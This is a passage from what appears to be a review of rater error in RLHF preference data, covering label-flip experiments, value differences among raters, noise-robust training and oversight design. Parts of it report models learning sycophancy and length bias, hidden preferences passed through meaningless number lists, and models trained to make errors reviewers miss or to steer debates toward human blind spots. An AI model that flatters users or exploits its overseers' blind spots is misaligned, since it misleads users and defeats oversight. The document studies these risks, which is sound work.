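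Wen and colleagues varied neither the time limit nor the raters' skill, so their experiment can't supply real numbers for the table. It does offer some clues about the passages. Groups of three to five people working without a time limit had chosen the correct answers for the benchmark, so the questions were within ordinary readers' abilities. The three-minute limit probably caused many of the mistakes that raters made even before RLHF. Time alone may not protect against persuasive errors, though. The model that learned from untimed judgements raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 24.1 points, about as much as the one that learned from Arena votes. (This is only indirect evidence, because a reward model may copy people's judgements badly.)

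Extra time is less likely to be enough when raters judge programs. The benchmark has 34 tests per problem on average, and a rater with an hour could write far more than the usual two or three. But in the pilot, raters avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. A rater who doesn't think of the input that breaks a program can keep testing it without finding the fault. Extra time didn't reliably help the students in Nairobi with reasoning problems either.

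Companies that hire experts don't always use their expertise. A rater with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a vendor had recruited specialists in specific areas of biology but, apart from one task, gave them the same work as everyone else. In the survey, 46% of workers said that several times a week or more, they received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Google had encouraged raters to skip specialised answers they weren't qualified to judge, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. Under that policy, a rater might judge how clearly a medical answer is written without checking whether the dose is correct.

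AI tools could make up for some of the skill that raters lack by writing harder tests, pointing out possible errors or arguing against an answer. Wen and colleagues note that researchers had mostly not tried such tools on subtle, misleading errors, where people most need help. Letting a language model choose the better answer itself would still leave a bias towards long answers, though not quite the same bias that people have.

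## Training experiments: what each kind of error does to a model

Random labelling mistakes could be common in a dataset and barely affect the model, while a rarer error that always favours the same kind of answer could change how the model responds. Researchers can measure these effects by corrupting labels in a known way and training models on the result.

### Flipping labels at random

Besides the choice-swapping experiment, Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data after swapping the winner and loser in 0% to 50% of the 160,800 training pairs, chosen at random. Some models started from DeBERTa, a language model with 86 million parameters, and others from a version of Gemma with 2 billion. Wu tested them all on 8,552 other pairs with their original labels.

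Wu used two main measures. Accuracy is how often a reward model gives the recorded winner the higher score. The margin is the winner's score minus the loser's, averaged over all test pairs. The margin halved when about 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger, but accuracy hardly changed at first. The table gives results for the smaller model.

| Labels flipped | Equivalent share of careless labels | Fall in accuracy | Correlation between score and length |
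|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.9 points | 0.22 |
| 20% | 40% | 2.5 points | 0.22 |
| 30% | 60% | 4.5 points | 0.29 |
| 50% | 100% | 17.4 points | 0.15 |

The second column shows the share of careless labels that would produce each flip rate. A rater who guesses agrees with an attentive rater half the time, so two careless labels produce one flip on average. The smaller model's margin therefore halves when about 33% of labels are careless, and the larger model's when about 65% are.

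The Bradley-Terry formula explains why the margin falls so much faster than accuracy. Suppose 95% of labels on a kind of pair favour A, for which the formula gives a score gap of 2.9. Flipping 16.3% of the labels at random lowers A's share to 0.837 × 95% + 0.163 × 5% = 80%, which roughly halves the gap, to 1.4. A still scores higher, so the pair still counts as correct.

A smaller margin does little harm by itself. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to maximise its reward minus a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. Halving every score has the same effect as doubling the penalty, so a company can compensate by lowering the penalty.

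Errors are more serious when they change which response a model picks. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model picked a different response on 11% of test pairs than it did when trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% went from wrong to right. Wu could detect the damage statistically by comparing these models with ones trained on the original labels, but a company with only one dataset can't make that comparison.

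The flips were added to data that already contained errors, which Wu estimates at 10–15% of labels based on the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and raters. That estimate may be too low. If researchers and raters independently departed from a correct answer at the same rate, each would have to be wrong about 25% of the time to agree on 63% of pairs. Starting from 25%, about a third of all labels were wrong when the smaller model's margin halved. The 33% in the conversion is therefore carelessness added to whatever Anthropic's raters had already contributed.

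### How much random error a model can tolerate

Models also kept learning from very noisy labels in other experiments. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), random ratings replaced a share of the real ones, which is close to the coin-flip model of inattention. Accuracy on a standard test for reward models was 80% with a quarter of the ratings random, 76% with half and 72% with three quarters. It fell to 53%, about chance, only when all the ratings were random.

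Language models that learn directly from preference labels seem more sensitive to label errors. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) compares models' responses before and after DPO. On Anthropic's data, one model's responses after DPO beat its earlier ones 85% of the time with no added flips, 80% with 20% of labels flipped, and 70% with 40% flipped. Flipping 40% of labels corresponds to 80% careless labels, and even then the training did more good than harm.

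Models can tolerate this much noise because random errors tend to cancel across similar pairs, even if each pair has only one label. A company can also buy more labels to make up for careless ones. If raters pay attention with probability θ, it needs roughly 1/θ² times as many labels as it would with fully attentive raters to estimate a fairly close preference with the same precision. That is about 2.2 times as many when a third of labels are careless, and about 6 times when 60% are.

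### Where random error stops being harmless

Random flips may also make a reward model rely more on simple cues. In the table, the correlation between a response's score and its length rises from 0.16 to 0.29 as flips increase to 30%, plausibly because length is easier to learn from noisy labels than the signs of a subtle factual error. If so, random labelling errors can systematically bias the model towards long answers, even if careless raters don't favour them.

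Wu goes further and says that a model trained on pure noise ranks responses by length. With 50% of labels flipped, the ordinary correlation between score and length fell to 0.15 because the scores had bunched near zero, but the rank correlation was 0.39. Even the higher figure leaves most of the ranking unexplained by length. Reversing half the winners also removes all information from the labels, including any about length, so the pattern probably came from the starting model or from chance.

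To test whether flipped labels led to worse answers, Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected the response it scored highest, and a reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selections. With uncorrupted labels, the best-of-64 selection scored 0.335 higher than a random one. This gain shrank as the share of flipped labels rose, and disappeared at 50%. Yet every reward model, including those that had learned nothing useful, gave its own selections higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a company that watched only those scores would think its model was improving.

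The judge was trained on the same imperfect HH-RLHF labels, so the experiment measures closeness to the uncorrupted reward model more than the quality of the answers. Wu also didn't run full reinforcement learning, where errors could build up over many updates.

Another of Wu's experiments suggests that it matters which labels are wrong. Wu flipped 30% of labels, choosing the pairs with the smallest margins, those with the largest, or pairs at random. Flipping the smallest-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models. The smaller model picked a different winner on 40% of test pairs after those flips, compared with 23% after flipping the largest-margin pairs and 20% after random flips. Wu finds this worrying because people are least reliable when the margin is small.

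The result is surprising, though, because flipping clear pairs should mislead the model more than flipping close ones. Reversing a 95–5 split changes the Bradley-Terry gap by 5.9, while reversing a 55–45 split changes it by only 0.4, from 0.2 to −0.2. Wu doesn't say which model was used to measure the margins for sorting the pairs, and the finding needs to be replicated before anyone designs quality checks around it.

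Wu reversed every close pair, which is the systematic error a rater would make by picking the slightly worse response every time. Guessing would reverse only about half of them, so the experiment also doesn't test inattention.

### How a model learns a consistent lean

Researchers usually simulate bad labels of every kind by flipping labels at random. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, uses random flips to represent labels that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". But people who disagree because of their values favour the same kind of response each time, and a reward model learns that preference as if it were the intended one.

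*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives a hypothetical example in which raters label 20% of the pairs under stressful conditions, which make them 15 percentage points more likely to choose an immediately comforting response. On pairs that would otherwise split 50–50, the comforting response gets 50% + 0.2 × 15 = 53% of the labels. The reward model then scores that response 0.12 higher than the alternative.

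Reinforcement learning can then enlarge the lead. If λ (lambda) is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, the ideal trained model multiplies the odds of the favoured response by

exp(score gap / λ)

With λ = 0.1, a gap of 0.12 multiplies the odds by 3.3. Two responses that the original model gave equally often would now appear in a ratio of about 77 to 23. A 3-point lean in the labels has become a 27-point lean in the answers. Random flips on the same pairs would leave the labels at 50–50 and produce no lean at all. (Nobody has shown that stress affects preference labels in this way, and the choice of λ = 0.1 is only for illustration.)

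A consistent error has this effect only if it depends on something in the responses. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, shifting every rating by the same amount hardly changed the reward models' accuracy.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* tests this process on questions where the user states a false belief. For each question, the researchers had a language model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the top-scoring answer from a larger set of candidates made agreement with the mistake more common on these questions and less common on the rest. The test can't show that raters caused the difference in scores, because a reward model that can't identify the right answer could also score the wrong one higher.

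Before reinforcement learning begins, reward models may also exaggerate bias in the labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* concludes that reward models often rely on features such as length and jargon more heavily than the people whose labels they learned from.

### Models trained on different countries' raters

Differences in values can produce a lean like this if one group supplies most of the labels. Ali and colleagues fine-tuned models on different demographic groups' ratings, and the resulting models differed by a few points. Comparisons between countries show larger differences but can be misread in more ways.

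*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate copy of a general reward model on PRISM raters from each of seven countries. On new raters from the same country, average accuracy rose from 58.6% to 62.1%. Accuracy rose by 9 points for Mexico and fell by 2 for South Africa. Some of the gain may come from learning what PRISM conversations look like, which would help with raters from any country.

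In another version, Oh and colleagues kept only the labels that contradicted the general reward model, reasoning that these show what is distinctive about a country. Average accuracy fell to 46.9%, worse than guessing. The copies had apparently learned to reverse the general model's predictions, including many that matched the preferences of the country's raters. Oh and colleagues got better results by also giving less weight to labels that strongly contradicted the general model, which they considered more likely to be mistakes. That is a reasonable assumption about careless raters, but strong contradictions would also be the clearest evidence of a real difference in values.

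*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) avoided careless labels by using no raters. Language models turned the survey answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 artificial preference pairs, each with a realistic request, a response that fitted a respondent's values and one that didn't. The researchers then used DPO to train separate models for five countries and tested them on 900 dilemmas, such as whether to give employees equal bonuses or reward performance.

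Training on a country's pairs brought the model closer to that country's profile in a separate study of national cultures. The average error was up to 27.7% lower than with strong alternatives. People in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the new models' answers more typical of their country's values, though the researchers had selected the dilemmas on which the models differed most. The experiment shows that a model can learn a population's values when every training pair involves them, but ordinary preference data contains far fewer such pairs.

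A small exploratory study tested the opposite case, where the conversations were not about values. Two researchers trained four copies of a 0.5-billion-parameter model on PRISM labels from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. They used about 600 pairs per country and left out conversations that PRISM had set up to discuss values or controversial topics. They then gave the models up to 2,556 survey questions on social and political issues and compared the answers with public opinion in each country.

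None of the four models was reliably closer to its own country's opinions than to the others'. All of them were closest to American and British opinion, whichever country had supplied the labels. Their styles differed slightly. The American model used more colons and the British model used more question marks, but a classifier could tell their writing apart only 53% of the time.

This is weak evidence that neutral data is safe. The model was very small, and 600 labels may have been too few to change its opinions from pre-training. Many of the labels may also have been close to random. The researchers required a gap of only 2 points between the two responses on PRISM's 100-point scale, and raters in the same dataset sometimes changed their score for an identical response by 15 points or more. The stylistic differences might come from what people in each country asked about rather than which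 responses they preferred.

A very consistent bias in preference labels can pass to a model even when the labeled text is meaningless. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a language model continue lists of numbers. A second copy of the model, instructed to love cats, supplied the preference labels. After DPO on up to 30,000 of these pairs, the first model's preference for cats rose by 5.5 points compared with a control. When they reversed the labels, it fell by 7.9 points.

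The effect was weaker for pandas. Human raters probably couldn't produce the effect, because the judge relied on differences that no person could see. It chose the number lists that its preference for cats made most probable relative to a neutral version of itself. The risk is therefore mainly to companies that replace human raters with language models. The experiments so far suggest that human raters' values affect a model most when the responses differ in ways that are relevant to those values.

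### Automatic estimates of label noise

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to count the errors in five existing datasets automatically, using the open-source tool Cleanlab to flag suspicious labels.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
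| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People, through votes on Reddit | 47.8% |

Cleanlab trains a model on part of a dataset and uses it to predict the labels in the rest. It repeats this with different parts until it has a prediction for every label from a model that wasn't trained on that label. It then flags the labels where the model confidently predicts a different one. A flagged label doesn't fit the pattern of similar items, which can happen for several reasons besides a mistake.

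One reason is the data format. Pan and colleagues list 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF, exactly twice its 160,800 training pairs, so they seem to have treated each response as a separate item labeled "winner" or "loser". But a response wins only relative to its partner. Suppose responses are rated from 1 to 5 for quality, and one pair has a 5 and a 4 while another has a 2 and a 1. A careful rater picks the 5 and the 2. A model that is given one response at a time will predict that the 4 wins and the 2 loses, so it could flag two of these four labels even though the rater made no mistake.

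HelpSteer's raters scored each response separately, so its labels don't have this problem. The gap between 4% and 39% may therefore reflect the format more than how careful the raters were. A low figure also doesn't mean that raters agreed, since raters disputed 24% of the pairs in HelpSteer2, the later version of the dataset.

Differences in values can also produce flags. If 80% of raters prefer balanced answers about voter identification and 20% prefer answers that take a side, the model will learn to predict the balanced answer, and the minority's sincere choices will look like errors. If most raters share a bias, such as falling for confident false answers, Cleanlab will tend to accept their labels and flag those of the few who checked the facts.

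Pan and colleagues use the estimate to decide how much data their training method should ignore, so it would ignore about 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF. They tested the method only on the three datasets with few flagged labels, after flipping up to 20% of the labels themselves. It predicted the original labels better than ordinary training did, which is good evidence that it can find planted mistakes, but not that it would keep the labels of a sincere minority. They acknowledge that the method depends on good labels being more consistent with similar items than bad ones are.

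### Training methods that correct for noise

Several other methods are designed to make training robust to bad labels, and they work well on random flips. With 40% of labels flipped, one robust version of DPO in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* won 82% of comparisons, while ordinary DPO won 70%. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a small model trained with its method on flipped labels beat one trained with ordinary DPO on the original labels 53–55% of the time, and that its win rate was highest with the most flips. Correcting every flip would only restore the original labels, so some of the advantage probably came from another feature of the method.

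These methods generally assume that each pair has one true preference and that some recorded labels depart from it by mistake. The simplest ones assume the same flip rate everywhere. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lets the rate depend on the pair, which suits raters who guess more often on hard items. Neither approach fits disagreements over values, because no label has been flipped. Suppose every rater is attentive and 62% prefer A because two groups want different things. A method that assumes a 20% flip rate will calculate A's true share as (0.62 − 0.2) / (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 70%, giving the minority less influence than it had in the raw labels. *CleanRM* (2026) adds a small set of trusted labels to identify the true preference, but one of its examples of noise is a rater who values emotional validation. Whoever supplies the trusted labels therefore decides whose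 values count as noise. That is appropriate for enforcing a written rule if the trusted labels follow it, but not for learning what a varied public wants.

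## What each answer implies for the design of oversight

Training methods that correct for noise depend on assumptions about which labels are mistakes, and other ways of improving labels depend on assumptions about what causes the mistakes. Higher pay helps if raters aren't trying, and recruiting different raters helps if the current ones want the wrong things.

The table gives the likely effect of common remedies on five causes of bad labels. The entries are judgements based on the evidence so far, and few come from direct experiments on preference labels.

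| Remedy | Inattention | Value differences | Missing opinions | Unclear instructions | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More labels per pair | Helps | Harms if the pool leans | No effect | No effect | Harms, by adding false confidence |
| Golden questions | Helps | Harms if they touch on values | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Better pay and more time | Helps | No effect | Little effect | Little effect | Helps if raters can find the error |
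| Removing raters who disagree | Helps a little | Harms | No effect | Harms | Harms |
| Clearer rules | Little effect | Helps enforce a rule, but hides opinion | Little effect | Helps | Helps if the rule names the bias |
| An "unsure" option | Harms if raters use it to skip work | No effect | Helps | Helps reveal the problem | No effect |
| A balanced pool | No effect | Helps | No effect | No effect | No effect |
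| Separate models for groups | Harms | Helps | Harms | Harms | No effect |
| Deliberation | Helps | Can help, or silence minorities | Helps | Helps | Can expose the bias or spread it |
| Principles chosen by the public | No effect | Helps | Little effect | Helps | Little effect |
| Expert raters | Little effect | Harms if experts want different things from users | Little effect | Little effect | Helps on facts |
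| AI help for raters | Helps | Harms if the AI leans | Harms, by supplying an opinion | Little effect | Can help or harm |
| AI labels | Helps | Harms | Harms | Little effect | Replaces one bias with another |

### Remedies for careless or confused raters

Extra labels cancel out random slips, but they don't resolve disagreements between attentive raters. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites a study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which raters judged whether one sentence follows from another. They kept disagreeing as the researchers collected more ratings, so noise alone couldn't explain the disagreement. Extra labels don't remove a shared bias either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* cites evidence from other kinds of machine learning that more data doesn't reliably stop a model from amplifying a bias.

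A company might get more out of its labels by asking raters how sure they are. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, asks in its research agenda whether giving confident labels more weight would improve training. It might, because raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their strong preferences more often than their slight ones. But this weighting would also give more influence to whichever group feels more strongly, and a rater who believes a confidently stated falsehood may be very sure of the choice.

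Golden questions (items with known answers) and better pay target low effort. In the experiments described earlier, golden questions helped identify careless raters, and a $1 bonus improved work on some tasks. Researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed warned that golden questions miss problems if they don't resemble the rest of the data. A set of short factual exchanges, for example, would be a poor test of how carefully raters read long essays. Kraus and Kroll also recommend practice rounds with feedback, which reduce misunderstanding, and short sessions, which reduce fatigue.

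Clearer rules suit some tasks better than others. Kraus and Kroll place labelling tasks on a scale from those with a single right answer, such as counting how often a name appears in a document, to those where people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, such as identifying political language. They advise researchers to remove disagreement at the first end and keep it at the second, because rigid definitions stop raters from using their ordinary understanding of a concept. A rule to prefer the shorter answer would make raters agree about style, but the company would no longer learn which style people like.

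### Raters with no clear preference

Sometimes a rater finds both responses acceptable but has to pick one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) treats this as a separate source of variation, alongside inattention and differences in how raters interpret the task.

Forcing raters to choose can change which response wins. Suppose 35 of 100 raters prefer A, 25 prefer B and 40 have no preference. If all of them must choose, and 30 of those 40 pick B for its livelier opening while the other 10 pick A, B wins by 55 to 45. With a "no preference" option, A would lead by 35 to 25.

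If raters can mark ties, a rater in a hurry can mark every difficult pair as a tie. To prevent this, a company can require a choice first and then ask whether the rater had a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding labels with no preference behind them, or giving them less weight. They recommend improving the question and interpreting the answer cautiously when raters form an opinion while answering.

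Discussion can help people form an opinion. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites a 2024 study by Tessler and colleagues in which a language model helped small groups find common ground on divisive political issues by combining their written views into shared statements. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) reports that raters who labelled hate speech together came to understand each other's views better.

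Neither result shows that discussion makes labels more accurate, and a group can pressure a minority into dropping a sincere view. A company could collect a private label before the discussion and another afterwards, and keep both.

### Remedies for differing values

If raters want different things, the company needs a pool of raters that resembles the model's users. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* recommends building one the way survey researchers do, by defining the target population, setting recruitment quotas for each group, and weighting to correct any remaining imbalance.

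Weighting labels to match a model's users makes the result less precise. If a pool has 80 liberals and 20 conservatives but the users are evenly divided, each conservative's label has to count four times as much as a liberal's. The result is then only as precise as one from a balanced pool of 64 raters, and a careless conservative distorts it four times as much as a careless liberal. It is better to recruit a balanced pool from the start.

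A company can also model groups separately. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes one such method, jury learning, as selecting a juror from each representative group. The developer decides openly whose views count, and could use six liberals and six conservatives for questions about voter identification and a different jury for medical advice. *Beyond Majority Voting* instead groups raters by how often they agree with each other. This suits tastes that a rater's background doesn't predict, but careless raters with the same habit, such as always picking the longer response, would also form a group.

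Even with a separate model for each group, the company must still decide how to combine the groups' preferences. Suppose response X satisfies 90% of the majority and 20% of the minority, while Y satisfies 70% and 60%. If the majority makes up 80% of users, X satisfies 76% of all users and Y satisfies 68%. The company would choose X to maximise average satisfaction, or Y to protect the worst-served group. Distributional reward models, which predict the spread of raters' scores, can flag such conflicts, but those tested so far often miss them.

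Another approach is to ask the public for principles. For *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), about 1,000 people in OpenAI's public survey rated criteria for a good answer and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, one criterion was that the answer should give arguments on both sides, and another was that it should take a clear stance.

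Hitzig and colleagues then tested whether these criteria predicted preferences for new responses. The 982 people in the test preferred the response that scored higher on the criteria slightly over 60% of the time. The criteria predicted the crowd's average ranking better, matching about 75% of its comparisons. Either random error or sincere differences between individuals would make a crowd easier to predict than one person, so this improvement doesn't show which was more common.

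An advantage of written principles is that people can read them and object, but someone has to settle conflicts between the principles. OpenAI's short version keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views in the pool.

### Experts and AI raters

Experts can find factual errors that other raters miss. The researchers interviewed by Harvey and colleagues considered experts the best raters, though often too expensive. But experts' tastes aren't necessarily representative. A doctor can check a dose, for example, but may prefer a more technical explanation than most patients would.

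The same researchers found that AI raters made fewer errors than people, but that the AI raters' errors were often harder to explain. Harvey and colleagues consider using AI a problem in itself when labels are supposed to record what people want, however consistent the AI's answers are. AI labels are therefore more suitable for applying a rule than for finding out what the public prefers.

AI can also advise human raters, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested simple forms of AI help on people who knew that the model was usually right but sometimes wrong. The help gave no overall advantage, but in one of the two studies, showing arguments for both answers improved people's accuracy when the model was wrong.

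Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from more optimistic research and found that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve. The researchers recommend comparing any form of AI help with trusting the model. If a model is right 85% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer is also right 85% of the time, so a method that gets raters to 80% accuracy is worse than trusting the model.

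### Treating values as noise

A company that mistakes minority views for carelessness may remove the people who hold them. In *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues tested three methods that rank raters by their labelling patterns and remove the lowest-ranked. They used two datasets in which other quality checks had already identified the careless raters: 19 of 123 people in a chatbot safety study and 40 of 207 in a survey of MTurk workers.

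On the MTurk data, no method told careless raters from genuine ones more accurately than treating everyone as genuine would have, so at least half of the people each method removed were genuine. In both datasets, removing more than about 5% of raters moved the average label further from the genuine raters' average.

The methods failed partly because they test for randomness. Most of the careless raters had labelling patterns much like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. Fleisig and colleagues conclude that careless raters are often less random than genuine ones.

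Suppose a pool has 70 attentive raters who share the same values, 20 attentive raters with different values, and 10 careless raters who always pick the longer response. The majority prefers the longer response on 80% of pairs, so the careless raters agree with the majority 80% of the time, while the attentive raters with different values agree with it 70% of the time. If the company removes the 20 raters who agree with the majority least often, it removes every attentive rater with different values and keeps every careless rater.

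Agreement rises after this filtering, so the company thinks the data has improved. The remaining raters may now be unanimous on a pair where the minority had firmly preferred the other response. The company could not tell from the filtered labels that its rater pool leans toward particular values.

Evidence from hate speech labelling also suggests that many dissenters do read the text. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) analysed posts on which raters had to highlight the words that justified their labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap in highlighted words was 0.59 for raters who chose different labels and 0.57 for raters who agreed. Some pairs of raters highlighted identical words but chose different labels.

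That is evidence against careless misreading, but it doesn't prove that the raters' values differ. Someone skimming a hateful post can still spot and highlight a slur. The dataset also has no information about raters' backgrounds, so the disagreement could come from cultural differences or from how each person interprets the categories.

### Treating noise as values

The opposite mistake is to treat careless errors as personal preferences and build personalised models from them. Suppose 1,000 raters each label 50 pairs at random. By chance, about 100 of them will pick the longer response at least 30 times, and about 100 others will pick the shorter one at least 30 times. A company that personalises its chatbot from these labels would give the first group long answers and the second group short ones, although neither group expressed any preference.

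Testing the personalised models on new labels from the same people would expose this mistake, because the apparent tastes would disappear. The test would miss a careless habit, such as always picking the longer response without reading, because a model that has learned the habit will predict the rater's next label perfectly. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should therefore establish whether a rater has stable preferences before personalising a model. A rater with a careless habit would still need further checks.

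Separate models for groups can do more damage. Suppose that in two countries, 90% of attentive raters prefer the more accurate response. In the first, raters are well paid and are attentive 90% of the time. In the second, low pay and short deadlines reduce this to 40%. Under the coin-flip model of inattention, the accurate response wins 86% of comparisons in the first country and 66% in the second. A separate reward model for each country would score the accurate response 1.8 points higher in the first but only 0.7 points higher in the second. Users in the second country could get less accurate answers because the company had underpaid and rushed its raters there.

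NUTMEG, the statistical model by Ivey and colleagues that estimates carelessness and group differences together, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In simulations where the groups rarely disagreed, it overestimated how often they did.

Both mistakes are easier to correct if the company keeps each rater's labels, because it can then change how much weight it gives each rater or restore raters it removed. If it keeps only the majority's choice for each pair, it has to collect the labels again.

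### A pilot to find the cause

A company could test its own raters before choosing a remedy. The following pilot would need 40 people who had stated their politics beforehand, 20 liberals and 20 conservatives. They would all judge the same 200 pairs:

- 70 factual pairs, in which one response contains an error that the company has verified
- 60 stylistic pairs, in which both responses have the same content but differ in length or format
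- 70 value-laden pairs, in which both responses are accurate but favour different positions

A week later, the raters would judge 40 of these pairs again (14 factual, 12 stylistic and 14 value-laden), with the positions of the two responses swapped. Harvey and colleagues note that researchers haven't agreed on the best interval between judgments. The company would also scatter 20 nonpolitical golden questions through the work, including some in which the longer response is plainly worse.

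Half of each political group would earn a bonus for choosing correctly on factual pairs and for answering short questions about the content of the responses. All raters would have to choose a response in every pair, and could then tick a box if they had no real preference.

Each rater would supply 260 labels, which would take 13 hours at three minutes per label. At Lambert's estimated prices, the 10,400 labels would cost between $10,400 and $104,000, plus bonuses.

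The table shows what each cause would look like if it acted alone. The numbers are invented but follow the coin-flip model. Raters pay attention 60% of the time in the first row and 95% in the others.

| Main cause | Golden questions right | Self-agreement | Agreement, same politics | Agreement, opposite politics | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | 80% | 68% | 68% | 68% | Improve pay and deadlines, or buy more labels |
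| Political values | 98% | 95% | 82% | 55% | Balance the pool, or train raters to apply a written rule |
| Personal taste or unclear instructions | 98% | 95% | 59% | 59% | Ask raters what they were judging |
| Missing opinions | 98% | 50% | 50% | 50% | Record "no preference" and drop those pairs |
| Shared bias | 98% | 95% | 91% | 91% | Check facts, and use experts or better tools |

The bonus provides another test of inattention. If it raises attention from 60% to 80%, the golden-question score should rise to 90% and self-agreement to 82%. With 20 raters in each payment group, the pilot could reliably detect a rise in self-agreement only if it were at least about 9 points, assuming that individual raters' rates typically vary by about 10 points.

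Personal taste and unclear instructions produce the same numbers, so the company has to interview raters to learn which is the cause. If one rater was judging accuracy and another friendliness, the instructions need to be clearer. If both understood the question but like different styles, the company could let users choose the length and format of their answers.

Shared bias shows up on the factual pairs, where raters agree with each other but often pick the response with the error. *Averaging Bias* (2026) offers a more specific test for one such bias. A single unsupported claim should fail a text that is being judged for faithfulness to its source, but a rater who goes by overall impression might still pass a text with nine supported claims and one invented one. The test compares raters' verdicts with two scores, one that requires every claim to be supported and one that averages across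 claims. If the verdicts follow the average at least as closely as the stricter score, raters are probably judging by overall impression. The test works only if the AI judge that checks the individual claims is very accurate.

Actual results would probably show both inattention and differences in values. Suppose that on value-laden pairs, raters repeat their own labels 80% of the time, agree with raters who share their politics 68% of the time, and agree with raters from the other side 56% of the time. The coin-flip model then implies that raters pay attention about 77% of the time. If they always paid attention, disagreement between raters with the same politics would fall from 32% to 20%, but disagreement between raters with opposing politics would fall only from 44% to 40%. The company should improve attention, but it also needs a balanced pool or a written rule.

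The causes may also differ between kinds of pairs. If self-agreement is high on stylistic pairs and low on value-laden ones, raising pay for everyone may waste money, because the raters evidently can pay attention. The value-laden pairs may be too hard, or the raters may have no opinions about them.

The pilot can diagnose errors on kinds of pairs, but diagnosing individual pairs would take far more repeats. Twenty people can't represent everyone who shares their politics, so a company should repeat the test with new raters before making an expensive change. It should also compare golden-question scores from the pilot with those from ordinary work, because raters may take more care in a study.

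### When raters can't check the work

Most of these remedies assume that someone can eventually establish which response is better. This becomes harder as AI systems produce work that people can't fully check, such as long programs or scientific arguments, and predictable errors are then much more dangerous than random ones.

Suppose one reviewer misses 10% of errors at random, while a second catches every error except one kind, which makes up 10% of the total. At first, both catch 90%. Training a model against the first reviewer doesn't reward one kind of error over another, and adding a reviewer who also misses 10% at random, independently of the first, reduces the share missed to 1%. Training against the second reviewer rewards the model for making the kind of error that reviewer misses. If the model eventually makes only that kind, the second reviewer catches none of its errors, and adding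 a reviewer with the same blind spot doesn't help.

An audit can measure random lapses by giving someone plenty of time to recheck a sample. It finds a shared blind spot only if the auditor has different knowledge or methods. The students who checked programs for Wen and colleagues tended to approve the same faulty programs, so an audit by another such student would probably have missed many of those errors.

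The same concern applies to AI safety research. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), published by UK AISI, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues consider plans to have AI agents do much of this research. They argue that even if the agents weren't trying to sabotage the work, training would concentrate their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The mistakes might also look unfamiliar to people, and agents built from the same model might make the same ones. The argument is theoretical, and the paper does not measure how often these problems occur.

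One proposed solution is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges smaller questions that come up along the way. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from UK AISI, explains that a debate can overcome random errors by asking enough questions, but has to avoid the questions that people systematically get wrong.

The post suggests assuming that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, though we don't know which ones. The debater who challenges a claim could then overrule the human's answers on up to that share. The other debater would win only with an argument that still holds after those changes.

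However, trained debaters may not ask ordinary questions. If people are wrong on 1% of the questions they normally face, but debaters learn to draw half their questions from that 1%, people will be wrong at least half the time. A reader asked how to measure the error rate when nobody knows the right answers. The reply was that teams of experts with more time could sometimes provide better answers for comparison.

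A political lean among raters is predictable too, so a model can learn to exploit it. To oversee difficult work, a company therefore needs reviewers who don't share the same weaknesses, and some verified test cases that it never uses in training.

### What developers and governments disclose

Developers publish little that would let outsiders diagnose their raters' errors. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites an analysis which found that reports on major models almost stopped describing raters' backgrounds or training after 2022. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual assessment of AI developers, lists training data among the subjects companies are most secretive about.

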